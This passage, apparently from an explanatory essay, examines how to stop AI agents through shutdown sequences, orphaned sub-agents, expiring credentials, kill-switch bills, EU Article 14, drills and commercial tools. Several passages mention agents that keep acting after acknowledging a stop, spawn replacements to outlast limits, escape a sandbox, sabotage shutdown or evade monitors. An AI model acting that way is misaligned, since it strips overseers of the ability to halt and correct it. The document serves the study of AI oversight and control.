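2. The stop order reaches the sub-agents, including any that the ordering sub-agent has started.
3. Staff find the unfinished actions and decide which to complete and which to reverse.
4. The clinic revokes the credentials that its agents use to order and pay.
5. The clinic asks the supplier to cancel, and the supplier asks the courier. Either can refuse.

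According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent to another system, such as a payment. The business therefore has to check whether the payment is pending, complete or can still be stopped.

The third and fourth steps also conflict. Immediately revoking credentials prevents new orders, but it also stops the sub-agent from cancelling the one it has just placed. Leaving the credentials in place gives a faulty agent more time to act. The clinic could replace them with credentials that allow only cancellations, or have a person do the clean-up, but it would have to prepare either arrangement beforehand.

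An agent's own confirmation is weak evidence that the work has stopped. In a hypothetical case from Eurasia Review, a military supply system's main screen acknowledges a stop order while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. The clinic should check the supplier's order book and the bank's records, which its agents don't control.

According to Gulf News, guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in August suggests that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. Cutting the link to the model also affects sub-agents that nobody remembers starting, which stopping agents one at a time could miss. Without a model, these sub-agents can't plan another step. However, a payment already in a queue doesn't need a model and will still go out.

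### Orphaned sub-agents

An orphaned sub-agent keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped. Recursive shutdown deals with this by following the record of which agent started which. It first blocks the parent and all the agents below it from starting new ones, then stops the parent, its sub-agents, their sub-agents and so on. Without the block, an agent near the bottom could start another before the shutdown order reached it.

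How many agents stop depends partly on who delivers the stop order. Suppose an agent starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three, and each of those starts three more, making 40 agents. If each agent passes the order to its own sub-agents and 99 per cent of these messages arrive, about one agent will keep running on average, because a lost message also cuts off every agent below it. A controller outside the group that sent the order directly to all 40 would miss 0.4 agents on average, and it could repeat the order to any that hadn't stopped. The controller needs a complete list of the agents, which it should keep itself because a list in a parent agent's memory may disappear when that agent stops.

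Limiting agents' lifespans works even without a list of the agents. Each agent gets credentials that expire after, say, 15 minutes unless the controller renews them, so an orphan that nobody knows about soon loses its access. Jim Sherlock, a security executive quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, recommends credentials of this kind so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, adds that any delegated task should inherit the same limits. Otherwise an agent could start a replacement with a fresh 15 minutes just before its own time ran out, and the chain could continue indefinitely.

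The drawback is that healthy agents also stop if renewals fail. Similarly, leases on working machines expired in the AWS outage because the database needed to renew them was down. Shorter lifespans give orphaned agents less time to do damage, but also give engineers less time to repair the renewal system.

A cap limits how many agents can be running when a stop fails. It has to cover an agent and all its descendants, because a limit of three sub-agents per agent would still allow 1,093 agents after six generations. The count must also include orphans, the sub-agents still running after their parent has crashed. Otherwise, a parent that keeps crashing and restarting could leave more behind each time. If orphans are counted, a parent's failure to start new sub-agents also warns staff that old ones may still be running.

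If a stop order failed completely, 50 agents that each run for at most 15 minutes and take one action a minute could take up to 750 more actions. That could still be serious if the actions were payments, but the owner could work out the limit in advance.

None of this applies to the supplier's sales agent, which is working on the clinic's order but is not the clinic's sub-agent. A marketplace could extend limited lifespans to every owner's agents by issuing short-lived trading permits and refusing to renew them during a halt, but nobody issues such permits in an open environment.

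### The American bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would place the duty to stop on companies that run very large models, instead of on the owners of agents. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. It would cover a company that meets three conditions:

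- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at market prices, or a product that includes such a system.
- It makes the system available to others, for example as a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The company would need to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* also lists reducing a model's computing power and disabling single capabilities as requirements, but under the bill the Secretary of Homeland Security only has to consider requiring these milder measures.

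The Secretary could order a halt after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would carry out the order. Covered incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

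Such an order would stop every agent that ran on the model, whoever owned it. But the triggers are poorly suited to failures that emerge from a group. In the forty clinics case, each agent pursues exactly the goal its owner intended, so only deaths or damage that had already happened could justify an order. If the agents ran on several companies' models, the Secretary would need several orders. The developer could not stop copies of a model running on other people's machines.

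The bill also excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. Officials could argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, but the bill doesn't specify whether the exclusion would still apply.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States and let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, which blocked the shortcut but did not defeat the bill. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead.

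The House bill had not passed by mid-September either. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) called substantive action unlikely in the near term because the House was about to recess until after the November elections. It also describes a rival House bill, the Frontier Act, under which the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", which would let officials act before an incident. Semafor described another bill, which Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were drafting, as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

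### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has passed a stop requirement, but it doesn't apply yet. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses like these, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

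| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | The most expensive models, from companies that earn a great deal from them | Systems in high-risk uses, whatever they cost to develop |
| Who may stop the system? | The company; the Secretary of Homeland Security can order it to | People whom the organisation using the system assigns to oversee it |
| What triggers a halt? | For an official order, a covered incident | The overseers' judgement |
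| How does activity resume? | No rule, apart from a successful appeal | No rule |
| When does it apply? | Only if it becomes law | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The phrase "safe state" improves on the American bill, because how a system stops can matter as much as whether it stops. For an ordering agent, a safe state might mean that no order is half-placed. But Article 14 deals with one system at a time. Suppose a hospital, its supplier and a courier all have high-risk systems with proper stop buttons. Pressing the hospital's button could leave the other two systems running, and Article 14 doesn't require the hospital's overseer to warn anyone.

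### Stopping as an institution

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, thinks that talk of buttons and switches leaves out most of the problem. A law on stopping has to settle what people can interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. This is fairly simple for an escalator, because anyone who sees a trapped person can press a marked button. Yet at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man caught at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

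Chemical plants are hard to stop because they have to shut down in sequence, and railways because stopping one train affects others. Perez considers AI agents even harder to stop, because many parties share control, a stop in one place may leave the activity running elsewhere, and a capable system may try to get around the stop.

Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents to see how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, roughly 80 per cent involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing means were mostly technical for physical harms and agentic systems, and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms.

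The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop AI systems. Collections of incidents record harm that somebody noticed, so they tend to miss cases where people stopped a system early enough. The figure also relies on language models' judgements about a hypothetical question, whether a stop would have been possible.

Perez surveyed forty legal instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

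Perez's four questions work well on the forty clinics when they order separately by email. Each clinic has the means and authority to interrupt its own agent, but it lacks evidence because the pattern appears only when someone combines all the orders. The supplier might notice its stock running low, but it has no right to stop the clinics' agents and little reason to turn away customers. The finding that agentic systems mostly lack the technical means to stop doesn't fit this case, so it may not apply to groups of agents with many owners.

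Perez proposes requiring a working stop at every site where someone can halt an agentic system, creating emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure, and giving regulators and independent evaluators access to evidence. Access to evidence would help the clinics most. Forty working stops wouldn't help if nobody knew to use them, and forty stops that tripped separately could repeat what happened in May 2010, when trading firms paused one by one and left the market without buyers. Emergency powers could halt all forty agents at once if they used the same model, but that would also cut off the model's other customers because of a glove shortage.

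### Stand-down drills

An organisation can test whether it can stop its own agents by rehearsing a shutdown. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill. The drill has to take place while the agents are working as a team. The organisation tells them to stop, then checks that they are no longer doing anything and can no longer access its systems.

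Tsipursky suggests how a broadband company could test whether it can stop an agent. An employee gives a test agent several harmless, simulated changes to make, including a message to a contractor and an account update that wait in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Someone then checks independently, without relying on the dashboard's status light, that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

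In a stop drill for agents with several owners, each company would have to take part and check its own records. One company would issue the stop order, and all would report the time of their agents' last action. The drill should include a sub-agent started seconds before the order, because the newest agent is the one most likely to be missing from a record of the group. It should also include a shared file containing instructions, since some of OpenAI's later agents picked up material that earlier ones had left behind.

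Drills can reveal a broken stop mechanism more easily than they can prove that one is reliable. After 30 successful drills in a row, the failure rate could still be nearly one in ten, at 95 per cent confidence. Agents that stop during harmless work may also behave differently when stopping would keep them from finishing a task they have been trained to pursue persistently.

### Commercial kill switches

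Several companies were selling kill switches for agents by 2026. Straiker announced one in August in a press release, *As AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026). Axios describes another from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, and Cybernews reports on CrowdStrike's in *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. The descriptions below are the sellers' claims, and the accounts cite no independent tests.

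| Seller | What the seller claims |
|---|---|
| Straiker | Takes a coding agent or a company's own custom agent offline within seconds, when security staff decide to |
| MuleSoft | Halts one request, session or agent, or a company's whole account, and blocks the agent's credentials even if it tries to evade the order |
| CrowdStrike | Ends an agent where it is running, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its access to the company's network |

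All three would be most useful where a single organisation governs all the agents. A clinic could use one to stop its own purchasing agent, but not the supplier's agent or those of the other 39 clinics. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet. He advises companies to control their own agents and block other people's agents from abusing their systems.

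Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop. A test of Anthropic's automated monitoring supports him. Axios reports that half of the 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and that the monitor caught only eight every time. A kill switch connected to that monitor would not have been triggered in many of the cases it was meant for.

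A partial solution is to give every agent an identity separate from that of the person who started it. Sherlock recommends this, along with a gateway that inspects agents' tool calls for sudden spikes or repeated refusals. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House announced in September, would have the federal standards institute develop ways to discover agents, track them and verify who built them. Separate identities would have helped OpenAI, whose agents shared credentials, but they would help less with the forty clinics, where people could know which agent placed each order without realising that anything was wrong.

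### When stopping does harm

A halt can cut off a service that people depend on, and the cost adds up if most alarms are false. Suppose a one-day halt of the purchasing agents costs each of the forty clinics $500 in staff time, or $20,000 in all. If one alarm in a hundred is correct, the clinics spend $2 million on halts for each real failure they interrupt, which is far too much to prevent a shortage of gloves. In a system that checks prescriptions, a halt could also injure patients.

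The best response is to make stopping less disruptive by keeping something else ready to do the work. The House bill suggests moving services to a backup or an earlier version of the model, and Perez calls for fallbacks that don't use AI at all. An earlier version may share the fault, so a fallback without AI is safer where lives depend on the service. Staff would have to practise using it, or they may forget how to check prescriptions by hand.

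The House bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. But an emergency order would only have to be proportionate to the incident, and the company would notify users after receiving it. A hospital could therefore learn of a halt when its software stopped working.

### Who holds the power to stop

A government with the power to stop AI systems could also use it without good reason, or without giving a reason. When the government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June, it cited a demonstrated way around their safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in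 law.

The House bill would provide some of that process. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, and the company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the request would be denied automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The order would also have no end date. It would be harder to abuse if it lapsed after a few days unless the Secretary renewed it with fresh evidence.

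Kennedy proposes leaving the decision to companies, which avoids giving this power to the government, but a company loses money whenever it stops its own product. IT Brew asks which company should press the stop button when an agent is built into business software, the seller or the customer, through its head of technology. The seller may see the same fault at many customers, while the customer knows what will break if the agent stops. Their contract could let either of them pause one agent immediately but require both to agree before a wider halt, which would also make it harder for an intruder to use the button to shut down all of a company's agents.
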